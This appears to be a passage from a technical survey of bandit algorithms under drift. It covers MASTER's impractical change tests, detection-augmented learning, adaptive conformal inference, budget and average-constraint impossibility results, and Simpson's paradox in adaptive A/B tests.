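The same applies to the variation budget. If the means move by a fixed amount per round on average, V is proportional to T, and so is V^(1/3) · T^(2/3). Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, conclude that such gradual change rules out sublinear regret unless the environment settles down. This is true in the worst case, but some perpetual drift is harmless. For example, if the click rates of A and B rise and fall together, A stays the better choice.

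Knowing that regret is linear can still be useful, because an operator may accept losing a few percent of clicks indefinitely, particularly if a system that never adapts would lose more.

### MASTER: adapting without advance knowledge

The methods above that bound dynamic regret all need an estimate of S or V. In 2019, Auer et al. and Chen et al. published bandit algorithms that achieve near-optimal dynamic regret without one. In *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, Wei and Luo (2021) set out to do the same for a much wider range of problems, including reinforcement learning. Their method, MASTER, wraps an existing algorithm designed for stationary environments.

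MASTER requires the existing algorithm to produce an optimistic estimate in each round, one that is at least the best achievable mean reward as long as nothing changes. UCB's highest index can serve as this estimate. The algorithm must also have a known limit ρ(t), typically of order 1/√t, on how far its average reward over t stationary rounds can fall below the average estimate.

1. **Schedule copies of different lengths.** MASTER divides time into blocks whose lengths are powers of two. One copy of the algorithm spans the whole block. MASTER also divides the block into halves, quarters and so on, and decides at random whether to start a fresh copy in each piece. If ρ(t) is proportional to 1/√t, a block of 1,024 rounds will contain on average two copies lasting 256 rounds, four lasting 64 and eight lasting 16, along with copies of other lengths.
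2. **Run the shortest copy.** When several copies cover the same round, only the shortest makes the decision and learns from the result. The longer ones pause and later resume with their records intact. A fresh copy has no history, so it explores arms that an older copy would neglect. Short copies can detect large changes quickly, while small changes take longer ones.
3. **Check for rewards that are too high.** MASTER records the lowest optimistic estimate since the block began. In a stationary environment, average rewards should not rise much above it. When a copy finishes, Test 1 checks whether its average reward exceeded this level by a set margin. That would suggest that a neglected arm has improved.
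4. **Check for rewards that are too low.** After every round, Test 2 compares the average optimistic estimate in the block with the average reward. A large shortfall suggests that the leading arm has got worse.
5. **Restart or continue.** If either test fires, MASTER discards everything and starts again with the shortest block. If neither fires by the end of the block, it begins a new block twice as long.

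Suppose B's click rate rises to 0.7 while the main copy is showing A almost all the time. A fresh copy would try both messages, find that B is better and start receiving close to 0.7 clicks per visitor. The earlier estimates would have put the best achievable rate near 0.5, so Test 1 should eventually detect the change.

Wei and Luo prove that MASTER's regret is at most the smaller of √(L T) and V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + √T, up to logarithmic factors, where L is one more than the number of changes. No algorithm can achieve better rates, even if it knows L and V in advance.

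### Whether MASTER's tests can fire

The logarithmic factors matter a great deal. The margins in MASTER's tests include the factor 6(log₂T + 1) log(T/δ), where δ is the failure probability the proof allows. Test 1 multiplies this factor by 9ρ(t), and Test 2 multiplies it by 3ρ(t).

For a million visitors, the factor is at least 1,735. Since ρ(t) is at least 1/√t, even a copy that ran for all million rounds would have to exceed the recorded estimate by about 15.6 to trigger Test 1. Test 2 would require a shortfall of about 5.2. Rewards and estimates both lie between 0 and 1, so no change in the click rates can trigger either test.

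Gerogiannis and colleagues (2024) prove that a run must last at least 1.24 billion rounds before Test 1 can reach its threshold. The same arithmetic gives a minimum of about 80 million rounds for Test 2, whose margin is a third as large. Both numbers assume the most favourable conditions, with δ close to 1 and the test statistics at their largest possible values. With the limit ρ(t) that Wei and Luo propose for bandits, the minimum for a two-armed problem is 143 billion rounds.

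The regret bound has the same weakness. Gerogiannis and colleagues put back the constants and logarithms that Wei and Luo's notation leaves out, and find that the bound exceeds T for every run of up to 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds. For a million visitors, the bound is about 1.4 billion lost clicks. This is consistent with the claim that the bound has the best possible growth rate, which concerns only what happens as T becomes very large.

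They also simulated MASTER on problems with five arms and 100,000 rounds, averaging the results across 4,000 runs. The number of changes ranged from about 10 to over 3,000. MASTER detected no changes in any setting, and its regret was often close to that of an algorithm that restarted at random with a 5% chance in each round. The researchers kept MASTER's block length fixed instead of letting it double, but this does not explain the lack of detections, because the tests' thresholds were unreachable anyway.

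A bandit algorithm combined with a separate change detector did better. With 10 evenly spaced changes of moderate size, the detector-based algorithm of Besson and colleagues declared 8.3 changes on average. In a harder problem, where the worst arm rose to just above the best, it declared only 1.2. These counts include any false alarms, so the experiment is stronger evidence against MASTER's tests than for any particular replacement.

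### A disputed proof and a proposed replacement

The same three researchers went further in *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026), arguing that a lemma in MASTER's proof uses the wrong probability. MASTER decides at random when to start each copy. The lemma assumes that the probability of a start at a given time stays the same given that the block has not yet ended. The researchers object that the random draws influence when a restart ends the block. They doubt that the proof has an easy fix.

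The objection may be less serious than suggested. Whether a block is still running when round t begins depends only on what happened before t, and the draw for a copy starting at t is independent of those earlier events. A proof that considered the draws one at a time might therefore recover the original probability. However, the lemma's full condition also involves the estimate in round t, which the new copy can affect, so this argument is inconclusive. Whether or not the proof is sound, the practical problem with the test margins remains.

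The group's own replacement, detection augmented learning, first appeared in *DAL* (2025). It monitors rewards directly, whereas MASTER checks for violations of a regret bound. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which combines a stationary bandit algorithm with a change detector and a schedule of forced exploration. The method plays each arm in a chosen set once, follows the bandit algorithm for a while, and then repeats the cycle. If the detector finds a change in the rewards from the forced plays, the whole method restarts.

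With two messages and forced exploration in 1% of rounds, each message would get one forced showing per 200 visitors. In a stationary run of a million visitors, the 5,000 forced showings of B would lose about 1,000 clicks, compared with 138 for ordinary UCB. If the detector needed 50 observations of B to detect an improvement, collecting them would take 10,000 visitors. Detecting a change half as large would take about four times as many observations.

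Operators can run DAL without estimating how many changes will occur, when they will come or how large they will be. However, its regret bound assumes that every change is large enough to detect and that changes are far enough apart for the detector to collect its data. Operators may be unable to check these assumptions. The bound also covers only abrupt changes. For gradual drift, Gerogiannis and colleagues identify conditions under which the method works well.

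DARLING applies the same approach to reinforcement learning by having the system act at random in occasional episodes to look for changes. The guarantee also requires that the system have some chance of reaching the states where a change could occur, since a robot that never enters a room can't discover that the room has changed.

### Controlling the long-run error rate

Another option is to give up any guarantee about reward and control only how often a system is wrong. Conformal prediction does this for systems that give a range or set of possible answers, such as a range for tomorrow's sales. It uses past errors to make the range or set large enough that it misses the true answer only at a target rate, say 10% of the time. The standard method relies on future data resembling past data, so drift can invalidate its guarantee.

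Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, add a simple correction. Let q(t) be the error rate that the method aims for in round t, and let err(t) be 1 if the set misses the true answer and 0 otherwise. After each round,

q(t+1) = q(t) + κ · ( target − err(t) ),

where κ is a small step size. A miss lowers q, which makes the next set wider, and a correct prediction raises q slightly, which makes the next set narrower. If q falls to zero or below, the set includes every possible answer and can't miss. If q reaches 1, the set is empty and must miss.

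These limits keep q between −κ and 1 + κ. Adding up the updates over T rounds shows that the total difference between the target and the errors equals the overall change in q divided by κ. Therefore

| average error − target | ≤ ( max(q(1), 1 − q(1)) + κ ) / ( κ T ).

With a target of 10%, a starting value of 0.1 and a step size of 0.005, the average error over 10,000 predictions must be within 1.8 percentage points of the target. This bound holds under any drift, including changes at a constant rate, because the proof makes no assumption about how the data arise. However, the system must learn the true answer after every prediction, which a bandit algorithm can't do for the arms it didn't play.

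An average error rate can hide a long run of failures. Suppose sales are so steady that the system is right 1,800 times in a row. Each correct prediction raises q by 0.0005, so q climbs from 0.1 to 1 and the ranges become narrower. Sales then become erratic and the system misses 200 times in a row, with each miss lowering q by 0.0045 until it is back at 0.1. The error rate over all 2,000 predictions is exactly 10%.

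A larger step size shortens such failures. With κ = 0.05, the same pattern would consist of 180 correct predictions followed by 20 misses. But every miss would change q by 0.045, so the ranges could widen and narrow sharply from one prediction to the next. The bound also does not limit their width, so a system could meet the target by giving nine uselessly wide ranges for every empty one.

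## What happens when the constraints change

The guarantees so far concern rewards or error rates. Many systems also have to stay within a limit, such as a budget, which makes each decision affect later ones. In an ordinary bandit problem, showing the wrong message to one visitor loses at most one click. If showing a message costs money, the same mistake also leaves less to spend on later visitors, who may be worth more.

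### Budgets that run out and limits on the average

Constraints take two main forms. In the first, called bandits with knapsacks, each play of an arm earns a reward and consumes one or more resources, such as money or stock. Every resource has a fixed budget, and the run ends when any resource is used up. The system can also skip a round, which earns nothing and uses nothing. An advertiser with a fixed sum to spend and a shop setting prices for a limited stock both face this problem.

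The second form, a long-term constraint, limits an average over the run. The system may exceed the limit for a while as long as the average ends up near or below it. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, give the example of a wireless transmitter that should get as many messages through as possible while keeping its average power below a threshold.

Either the limit or the amount each arm uses can drift. *Online Ad Procurement in Non-stationary Autobidding Worlds* (Liang, Lu and Zhou, 2023) describes causes of drift in online advertising, including seasons, market trends and competitors who click on an advertiser's ads to exhaust its budget.

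### A price on the constraint

The usual way to handle both forms is to put a price on the constraint. Write λ for the price and cost(a) for the amount that arm a uses per play. In each round, the algorithm favours arms with a high value of

reward(a) − λ · cost(a),

and afterwards it adjusts the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + μ · (cost − limit)).

Here μ is a small step size. The price rises after a round that exceeds the limit and falls after a round that stays below it, but never drops below zero. For a budget, the limit per round is the budget divided by the number of rounds. *Efficient Constrained Regret Minimization* (2012) is an early example of this approach for average limits and also covers bandit problems.

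Suppose the website from the earlier examples may show message A to at most 60% of its visitors. Each showing of A counts as 1 and each showing of B as 0, and the average may not exceed 0.6. With click rates of 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, A is the better choice as long as the price is below 0.2. For 10,000 visitors, a natural step size is 1/√10,000, or 0.01, so each showing of A raises the price by 0.004 and each showing of B lowers it by 0.006. If the site already knows the click rates, it shows A to the first 50 visitors, which brings the price to 0.2. The price then stays near 0.2, where its increases and decreases balance only if A gets 60% of the visitors.

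If the limit drops to 0.3, the method adapts almost immediately. Showing A now raises the price by 0.007 and showing B lowers it by 0.003, so A's share falls to 30%. The right price is still 0.2, because an extra showing of A is still worth 0.2 clicks.

The price lags when that value changes. If B's click rate falls to 0.1, the right price becomes 0.4. The price takes 50 visitors to get there, and the site shows A to all of them, which is 20 more showings than the limit allows. The update rule makes this excess unavoidable. While the price is above zero, its rise equals μ times the total excess over the limit, so a rise of 0.2 always requires an excess of 0.2/μ.

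A larger μ would shorten the lag, but the price would swing more from round to round, which reduces reward. In the proofs, the two effects typically balance when μ is of order 1/√T, so prices move more slowly in longer runs. With a million visitors and μ = 0.001, the same adjustment takes 500 visitors and 200 excess showings.

A proof can require a much smaller step size still. *Bandits in Flux* (Si Salem, 2026) uses 1/(M√T), where M is 4((3K + 2)/ρ + 1)² for K arms. The margin ρ is how far below the limit the system could stay in every round if it chose its arms for safety alone. On the website, ρ is 0.6 because showing only B has no cost. M is then about 820, and at that step size the price would take about 411,000 of the million visitors to rise from 0.2 to 0.4.

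### Why drift can make a budget guarantee impossible

A price that adjusts faster would not solve the budget problem, because the right amount to spend now can depend on rewards the system has not seen yet. *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (2018) shows this with a small example. Suppose a run has 1,000 rounds and a budget of 500 plays. In each round, the system either plays the only arm or skips. A play earns 0.5 in the first 500 rounds. In the last 500, it earns 1 in a good world and 0 in a bad one.

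Let x be the expected number of plays the system makes in the first half. x is the same in both worlds because they are identical until the second half. In the good world, the best plan is to save the whole budget for the second half, which earns 500. The system earns at most 0.5x + (500 − x) on average, which is 1 − x/1,000 of the best result. In the bad world, the best plan is to spend the whole budget in the first half, which earns 250. The system earns 0.5x on average, which is x/500 of the best result.

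| Plays in the first half | Share of the best result, good world | Share of the best result, bad world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 250 | 75% | 50% |
| 333 | 67% | 67% |
| 500 | 50% | 100% |

With 333 early plays, the system gets two-thirds of the best result in both worlds. With fewer it does worse in the bad world, and with more it does worse in the good one. No rule, even a randomized one, can therefore guarantee more than two-thirds. The fraction stays the same if the run and the budget are both a thousand times larger, so regret grows in proportion to T.

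This fraction is a competitive ratio, the share of the best achievable reward that an algorithm is sure to obtain. It depends on the benchmark. The two-thirds figure comes from a comparison with the best sequence of plays, whereas the published example uses the best fixed mix, which plays with the same probability in each round until the budget runs out. In the good world, the best fixed mix plays half the time and earns 375. In the bad world, it plays every round until the budget runs out and earns 250. Against this benchmark, a system can secure 80% in both worlds by making 400 early plays. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* gives the same limit as its inverse, 5/4.

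The same book reports that, in the worst case over all problems, no algorithm can secure more than a fraction of order 1/log T, a much harsher limit.

None of the loss in the example comes from slow learning. Even if the system knew the reward of every past round exactly, it still wouldn't know how much of its budget to save. Without the budget, it could play in every round and lose nothing in either world. Liu, Jiang and Li (2022) point out in *Non-stationary Bandits with Knapsacks* that drift can hurt a constrained system even when there is nothing to learn.

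A rule that ignores the future will run out of money just before the valuable period. Ordinary UCB would play in every round of the first half, because playing earns more than skipping, and would have nothing left at round 501. Its record would look perfect until then. A price makes the system spend more evenly. With a step size of 1/√1,000 and known current rewards, the price method would make about 266 early plays. It would earn about 73% of the best result in the good world, where it is safer than UCB's spending, but only about 53% in the bad one.

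### When a safe action becomes unsafe

An average limit can fail differently, because the system may keep using an action after it has stopped being safe. Suppose an action costs 0.3 per round for 500 rounds and 0.7 per round for the next 500, against a limit of 0.5. After n rounds at the higher cost, its running average is

(150 + 0.7 n) / (500 + n).

This reaches 0.5 only when n is 500, at the end of the run. A system that classifies actions by their running averages would label this one safe throughout, although it exceeds the limit in each of the last 500 rounds. The cause is the same bias that distorts UCB's reward estimates.

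The price method would respond sooner. The price is zero during the first half because the action leaves slack. After the change, it rises each round by 0.2 times the step size μ, or about 0.006 when μ is 1/√1,000. If the alternative earns 0.2 less and costs 0.4 less, the system should switch once the price passes 0.5, about 80 rounds after the change.

An operator who checks only the average would see no breach at all. The running average never exceeds 0.5, and the action meets the limit exactly over the full run, because the slack of the first half cancels the excess of the second. Positive violation removes this cancellation by counting only the rounds above the limit:

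Positive violation(T) = sum over t of max(0, expected cost in round t − limit).

In the example, the net violation is 500 × (−0.2) + 500 × 0.2 = 0, while the positive violation is 100.

The appropriate measure depends on whether slack carries over. Money an advertiser doesn't spend in January is still available in June, so net violation is reasonable for a spending limit. A hospital can't use January's empty beds in June, so the operator needs to measure positive violation for that kind of limit.

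Even positive violation misses some breaches. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, calculate it from the expected cost of the system's mix of arms. A system that chooses with equal probability between actions costing 0.7 and 0.3 has an expected cost of 0.5 and no violation, yet half of its rounds exceed the limit. They chose this definition because counting actual costs would give even the best mix a violation proportional to T. The definition may be wrong for a limit that protects individual people.

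### Regret and violations cannot both stay small

The two examples above illustrate how constraints and drift interact, but they say nothing about how often this happens in deployed systems. The theoretical papers don't measure that either. What they prove is which guarantees are possible. The central negative result comes from Mannor and colleagues, and Mannor and Tsitsiklis, in *Online Learning with Constraints*, had stated it in an earlier version of the work. It concerns a game in which a learner chooses between two actions while an opponent decides whether each round is calm or strained. The names are added here, but the numbers are from the paper:

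| Action | Calm round | Strained round |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | reward 1, cost −1 | reward 1, cost 1 |
| Cautious | reward 0, cost −1 | reward −1, cost −1 |

The long-run average cost must not exceed zero. The benchmark is the best fixed mix of the two actions for the rounds that occurred. If half the rounds are strained, always being bold meets the limit exactly and earns 1 per round. If every round is strained, the learner can be bold at most half the time, and its average reward is 0.

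The opponent starts with strained rounds and continues until bold choices make up at most three-quarters of the learner's choices so far. If that never happens, the average cost stays above 0.5 and the learner breaks the limit. If it does, the opponent follows with an equal number of calm rounds.

Suppose the strained phase lasts 1,000 rounds. By the end of the 1,000 calm rounds that follow, always being bold would have earned 2,000 at an average cost of zero. The learner was cautious at least 250 times, so it has earned at most 1,750. The opponent then repeats the cycle. At the end of every cycle, the learner has earned at most 7/8 per round against a benchmark of 1, so it remains at least 1/8 per round behind no matter how many cycles pass.

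Mannor and colleagues also worked out the average reward a learner can guarantee. In this game, it is 1 minus the share of strained rounds, so 0.5 when half are strained. With a single constraint, no algorithm can guarantee more.

The same conflict arises even when the environment doesn't respond to the system's choices, as a variant with two fixed worlds shows. Suppose that in both worlds, one action earns 1 per round for the first 500 rounds and nothing for the last 500. It exceeds the limit by 1 in the first half. In the second half, it is 1 below the limit in one world and still 1 above in the other. The only other action earns nothing and is always 0.2 below the limit.

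In the first world, always taking the action meets the limit on average and earns 500. To match that, a system must take the action throughout the first half. If the second world follows, the system will have exceeded the limit by 500 and can recover only 100 by switching to the alternative. If it instead takes the action in only a third of the rounds in the first half, it can still meet the limit in the second world, but it earns only 167 in the first. Whatever share it chooses, either its regret exceeds 180 in the first world or its net violation exceeds 180 in the second, and both grow in proportion to the length of the run.

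### What is possible when change is limited

In these proofs, costs or rewards can change drastically for half of the run. Four papers cover what an algorithm can guarantee when change is smaller or the benchmark is weaker. *Approximately Stationary Bandits with Knapsacks* (Fikioris and Tardos, 2023) and the paper by Liu, Jiang and Li concern budgets. The papers by Stradi and colleagues and by Si Salem concern limits that apply on average. The table omits logarithms and factors that don't depend on T or on the amount of change.

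| Work | Assumption about change | Benchmark | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | V limits the movement from round to round, and W limits the total distance from the run's averages | Best plan made with full knowledge of all distributions | Regret of order √T + V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + W |
| Fikioris and Tardos | Each arm's lowest mean reward is at least σ_r times its highest, and its lowest mean cost at least σ_c times its highest | Best fixed mix until the budget runs out | A fraction ρ + σ_r · max(0, σ_c − ρ) of the benchmark, less a regret of order √T, where ρ is the budget per round |
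| Stradi and colleagues | C measures the total distance of the costs from constant values, while rewards may change freely | Best fixed mix that meets the limits over the whole run | Positive violation of order √T + C and regret of order √T + C√T |
| Si Salem | P limits the movement of the best safe mix, and V limits the movement of the rewards | Best sequence of mixes, each safe in its own round | Regret of order √(P T) or V^(1/3) · T^(2/3), whichever is smaller, and net violation of order √T |

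### Two guarantees for budgets

Liu and colleagues show that the variation budget V, which gave a useful bound for bandits without constraints, isn't enough when there are constraints. In the earlier budget example, rewards change only once, by 0.5, so V is 0.5 however long the run lasts. Yet the unavoidable regret is 125 in 1,000 rounds and grows with T.

The second measure, W, adds up how far each round's mean rewards and costs are from their averages over the whole run. In the good world, the average reward is 0.75 and every round is 0.25 away from it, so W is 250. If the reward had risen from 0.5 to 1 for only ten rounds and then fallen back, V would be 1 but W would be only about 10. A brief change does little harm because spending the budget evenly is still close to the best plan.

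The algorithm combines sliding-window UCB with a budget split evenly across rounds. In each round it uses the highest rewards and lowest costs that are plausible given its data, and picks the best mix that would use no more than that round's share of the budget. Operators need V to set the windows but don't need to know W. The researchers prove that no algorithm can avoid the W term in the worst case, even when W is known. Predictable seasonal changes count in full towards W, and the researchers leave open whether knowing such patterns could reduce the loss.

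Fikioris and Tardos accept a loss proportional to T and ask how small it can be. To spend evenly, a system could skip each round with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise play the arm that would be best without a budget. This would keep its expected spending within the budget and already earn a fraction ρ of what that arm would earn over the whole run. If costs can be as high as 1 per round and the budget averages 0.1, that fraction is only 10%.

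Their algorithm guarantees much more when rewards and costs vary moderately. Suppose the budget per round is 0.1, each arm's mean reward stays at or above 80% of its highest level, and each arm's mean cost stays at or above 90% of its highest. The algorithm then guarantees a fraction of 0.1 + 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 74%. The same paper proves that no algorithm can guarantee more than about 75% in this case if it doesn't know how much rewards and costs vary and must still guarantee a fraction ρ in the worst case. The algorithm's guarantee holds even if the environment reacts to the system's past choices.

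If an arm's reward can drop to zero, σ_r is 0 and the guarantee falls back to 10%. It also falls back to 10% if σ_c is no higher than ρ, although a variant that restarts at intervals can do better when costs drift slowly enough.

### Two guarantees for average limits

Stradi and colleagues' algorithm handles the limit without a price. It keeps a running average of each arm's costs and allows any mix of arms whose estimated cost, minus a margin for uncertainty, is within the limit. It chooses among these mixes with a method for adversarial rewards, so the rewards may change freely. The guarantee requires at least one arm that is strictly safe in every round.

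The C√T in the regret bound comes from bias in the running averages. If an arm's costs drift by a total of C, its average after N plays can be off by about C/N. The algorithm starts by playing every arm about √T times, which limits this error to C/√T per round, or C√T over the run. When the system observes every arm's cost after each round, N equals the number of rounds so far, and the regret bound improves to √T + C.

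With bandit feedback, even a little drift makes the bound useless. In a run of a million rounds, an arm whose cost is off by 0.5 for 2,000 rounds gives C = 1,000, so C√T is already a million. The researchers suspect, but have not proved, that some extra regret is unavoidable in this setting. The bound on positive violation is less sensitive to drift, but its constants are large. For two arms, one constraint and a failure probability of 5%, its √T term alone is about 183,000 in a million rounds.

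Si Salem obtains small regret and small violation together, which is consistent with the impossibility result because he uses a different benchmark. His comparison sequence may change from round to round, but it must be safe in every round, so slack in calm rounds can't offset violations in strained ones. In the game with bold and cautious actions, such a sequence earns 1 in each calm round and 0 in each strained one. When half the rounds are strained, it averages 0.5, which is the value Mannor and colleagues proved attainable.

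Even so, the part of his regret bound that uses V can't hold for constraints that change freely. Suppose there are three messages. The first two always get a click, and the third never does. In each round, an unseen coin toss decides which of the first two exceeds the limit by 1, while the other is 0.1 below it. The third is always 0.1 below. The click rates never change, so V is zero and the bound would make regret negligible compared with T. The benchmark always picks whichever of the first two is safe and gets a click every time. A system that can't predict the coin exceeds the limit by an average of 0.45 when it shows either of them. To keep the average within the limit, it can show them in only about 18% of rounds, so it loses about 82% of the clicks. The part of the bound that uses P still holds here, because the best safe mix keeps changing and P is proportional to T.

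The violation bound applies to the net excess, so an algorithm could satisfy it and still exceed the limit for half of the run, as in the example with costs of 0.3 and 0.7. The bound follows from the price update, because the total excess can't be larger than the final price divided by μ. The theorem requires a very small μ, which makes the bound weak. For the website with two messages and a margin of 0.6, the bound exceeds 1 per visitor in every run shorter than about 139 million visitors.

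Si Salem also tested the algorithm in a simulation with 25 arms, whose losses and constraints shifted six times. It had lower losses and violated the constraints less than a rival method that restarts at intervals. However, he reports results for the best settings that a search found for each method, and the step sizes in that search for updating the penalty for violations were thousands of times larger than those in the theorem. The simulation therefore suggests that updating the penalty faster can work well on one artificial problem, under settings that the proof doesn't cover.

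## Adaptive algorithms under drift in simulations and live experiments

### Quick to follow a rise, slow to react to a fall

The lower bounds are derived from problems in which changes occur where an algorithm is least likely to detect them. Garivier and Moulines also simulated a less adversarial problem, with three arms and 10,000 rounds, in which each play earned either 1 or 0. The probability of earning 1 was 0.5 for arm 1 and 0.3 for arm 2 throughout. For arm 3, it started at 0.4, rose to 0.9 at round 3,000 and fell back to 0.4 at round 5,000. The best choice was therefore arm 1, then arm 3, then arm 1 again.

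They ran ordinary UCB alongside discounted UCB, sliding-window UCB and EXP3.S, and tuned the parameters to the run length and the number of changes. Ordinary UCB moved to arm 3 very soon after the rise but took a very long time to return to arm 1 after the fall. Discounted and sliding-window UCB, the two versions that forget old data, performed almost equally well and wasted much less time around the changes than EXP3.S or ordinary UCB.

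Garivier and Moulines attribute the quick reaction to arm 3's confidence interval, which was still wide at round 3,000. Their version of UCB uses the bonus √(log t / 2n), which is smaller than the one in the website example. If every arm pays out exactly as often as its probability implies, UCB has played arm 1 about 2,720 times and arm 3 about 210 times by round 3,000. Because arm 3 is only slightly worse than arm 1, UCB is still trying it about once every 40 rounds, so it soon finds the improvement. If arm 3's payout probability had started at 0.1 instead of 0.4, UCB would have been trying it only about once every 700 rounds.

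By round 5,000, arm 3 has about 2,200 plays and an average of 0.85. Its average then falls slowly and is still 0.54 at round 10,000, above arm 1's 0.5. On this calculation, UCB would take about 6,300 rounds to return to arm 1, but only 5,000 are left. Luck would shorten the delay in some runs. The simulation's sliding window covered about 1,200 rounds, so rewards from arm 3's good period had left it by about round 6,200.

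The slow return reduces reward by about 500, which accounts for nearly all of UCB's dynamic regret of about 535. An operator who compared UCB with the best fixed arm would see no problem. Playing only arm 1 or only arm 3 earns 5,000 on average over the whole run, while UCB earns about 5,265 even though it plays the wrong arm throughout the second half.

In a second simulation, one arm's expected reward stayed at 0.5 while the other's moved smoothly up and down between 0.1 and 0.9. The forgetting versions of UCB tracked the cycles more closely than EXP3.S did. Ordinary UCB failed to identify the current best arm. The moving arm also averages 0.5 over a full cycle, so the two arms look much the same over a long history.

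Forgetting past observations hurts performance when old conditions return, so Nassar and colleagues tested an alternative in their simulation of arms that switch between two values. One algorithm started afresh whenever it detected a change. It had low regret with 10 arms, but with 50 arms it restarted too often to do well. A version of UCB that chose which past observations to reuse did better in both cases. The simulation favored this method because every arm kept returning to an earlier value. The comparison also covered only five sets of arms, with five runs on each.

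### How pooled data can favour the worse arm

Unlike the designer of a simulation, who knows every arm's true probability, the operators of a live system have only the data that the algorithm collected, and under drift those data can make the wrong arm look best. *Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024), a study from Amazon, illustrates this with a marketer who uses Thompson sampling to test a new message, B, against the current one, A. After day 8, the algorithm shows A to most visitors. On day 14, a significance test finds no clear difference, partly because so few people have seen B. A few days later, the marketer checks the daily results and finds that B had the higher success rate on most days.

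A small example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen.

| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 10 clicks from 500 visitors (2%) | 15 clicks from 500 visitors (3%) |
| Day 2 | 90 clicks from 900 visitors (10%) | 11 clicks from 100 visitors (11%) |
| Both days pooled | 100 clicks from 1,400 visitors (7.1%) | 26 clicks from 600 visitors (4.3%) |

B does better on both days, but A is well ahead in the pooled data. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It arises here because visitors in both groups clicked more on day 2, when most visitors saw A. Day 2 accounts for 64% of A's visitors but only 17% of B's, so the higher click rates that day raise A's pooled rate more than B's.

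The cause is the same bias in running averages that invalidates the UCB proof. If the algorithm plays two arms mostly at different times, their observed averages can differ even if their true means have always been equal. The reversal in the table requires both drift and a changing split. If the site had shown each message to half of its visitors on both days, day 2 would have had the same weight in A's average as in B's.

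An adaptive algorithm can then make the error worse. After day 2, an algorithm that relies on running averages tends to show A even more. Nearly all new visitors see A, so its average keeps rising as long as clicks stay high, while B's average stays low because hardly anyone sees it.

### False positives when recovery rates change

Clinical trials can have the same problem if they assign more patients to the treatment that is doing better. Recovery rates may change during a trial for reasons unrelated to the treatments, for instance because later patients are less ill.

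Suppose a trial compares two drugs that work equally well. The first 100 patients are split evenly between them, and each patient has a 30% chance of recovery. For the next 100 patients, the chance is 50%, and the trial gives 80 of them the drug that was ahead after the first half, or one chosen by coin toss if the drugs were tied. Even after a tie, the chosen drug would finish with an average recovery rate of about 42%, against 36% for the other, because a larger share of its patients came in the second half, when recovery was more likely.

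An ordinary significance test at the 5% level should give a false positive in one trial out of 20. A normal approximation puts the rate at about 26% when the test is applied to the pooled results of this trial. If the chance of recovery rose less, from 30% to 35%, the rate would be about 8%. If it did not rise at all, the rate would be about 5%, even with adaptive assignment.

The analysts could bring the false-positive rate back to about 5% by comparing the drugs within each half of the trial and averaging the two differences. A trial that kept assigning half of its patients to each drug could use the ordinary test, because the rise would affect both drugs equally. These figures come from one invented trial with a single jump, so they show how false positives can arise but not how common they are in medicine.

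### Weighting each result by its probability

For an algorithm that changes its split every day, Fiez and colleagues use inverse probability weighting. They divide the clicks on each message by the probability with which the system was showing that message on that day, and add up the results:

estimated gain(a) = sum over days of [ clicks on a that day / probability of showing a that day ].

On day 1 of the example, each message had a probability of 0.5, so A's 10 clicks count as 20 and B's 15 count as 30. On day 2, A's 90 clicks count as 90/0.9, or 100, and B's 11 clicks count as 11/0.1, or 110. The totals are 120 for A and 140 for B, so B, the better message, is ahead.

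These totals estimate the cumulative gain, the number of clicks a message would have received if every visitor had seen it. Exp3 applies the same correction to its losses, and its estimates are also right on average however the click rates drift. The system must record the probabilities it used, and none of them may be zero.

Fiez and colleagues claim that Simpson's paradox can never affect this estimate. That is true if the actual split matches the assigned probabilities exactly, as in the table, but with random assignment the counts vary. Suppose a site assigns 1,000 visitors by coin toss, and 480 see A while 520 see B. If A gets 48 clicks and B gets 51, A has the higher click rate (10% against 9.8%) but the lower estimated gain (96 against 102). Such chance reversals become less likely as more visitors arrive.

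The main drawback of weighting is higher variance. On day 2 of the example, each click on B counts ten times, so a single click changes B's estimated total by ten. The standard deviation of the difference between the two totals is about 36 clicks, nearly twice B's lead of 20. The estimate ranks the messages correctly, but two days of data are not enough to conclude that B is better. With an equal split on both days, the standard deviation would have been about 23. If the site had shown B to only 1% of visitors on day 2, it would have been about 106.

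An exploration floor, a minimum probability of trying each arm, keeps the variance from becoming extreme. Even so, weighting needlessly adds variance when nothing drifts. For an arm that gets half of the visitors on one day and a tenth on the next, the paper's formulas give the weighted estimate 1.8 times the variance of the pooled one. The pooled estimate is less noisy but can be biased when there is drift.

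If the click rates of all arms rise and fall by the same amount each day, the gaps between them stay constant and the analyst can use a less noisy method. The analyst takes the difference in click rates within each day, then averages these differences, giving more weight to days on which both arms had many visitors. In the example, day 1 gets a weight of 250 and day 2 a weight of 90. B is ahead by one percentage point on both days, so the combined estimate is also one point. If the gap changes over time, however, this method no longer measures which message would have collected more clicks.

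### Live tests with half the traffic each

Fiez and colleagues built an adaptive method, cumulative gain successive elimination, around the weighted estimate and tested it against Thompson sampling on live traffic. The method works in daily steps.

1. Each day, it splits visitors equally among the arms still in the test.
2. At the end of the day, it estimates the difference in cumulative gain between every pair of remaining arms and calculates a confidence interval that stays valid under daily checking.
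3. If an interval shows that one arm is behind another, the method drops the worse arm permanently.
4. It repeats these steps until one arm is left.

The equal split keeps the variance low, and dropping bad arms reduces the cost of the test.

The live tests assigned half of the visitors to Thompson sampling and half to the elimination method, with the same set of messages for both. Since both halves experienced the same drift on the same days, a lasting difference in reward per visitor is good evidence that the algorithms perform differently. Comparing rewards before and after switching algorithms could not separate the algorithm's effect from the drift.

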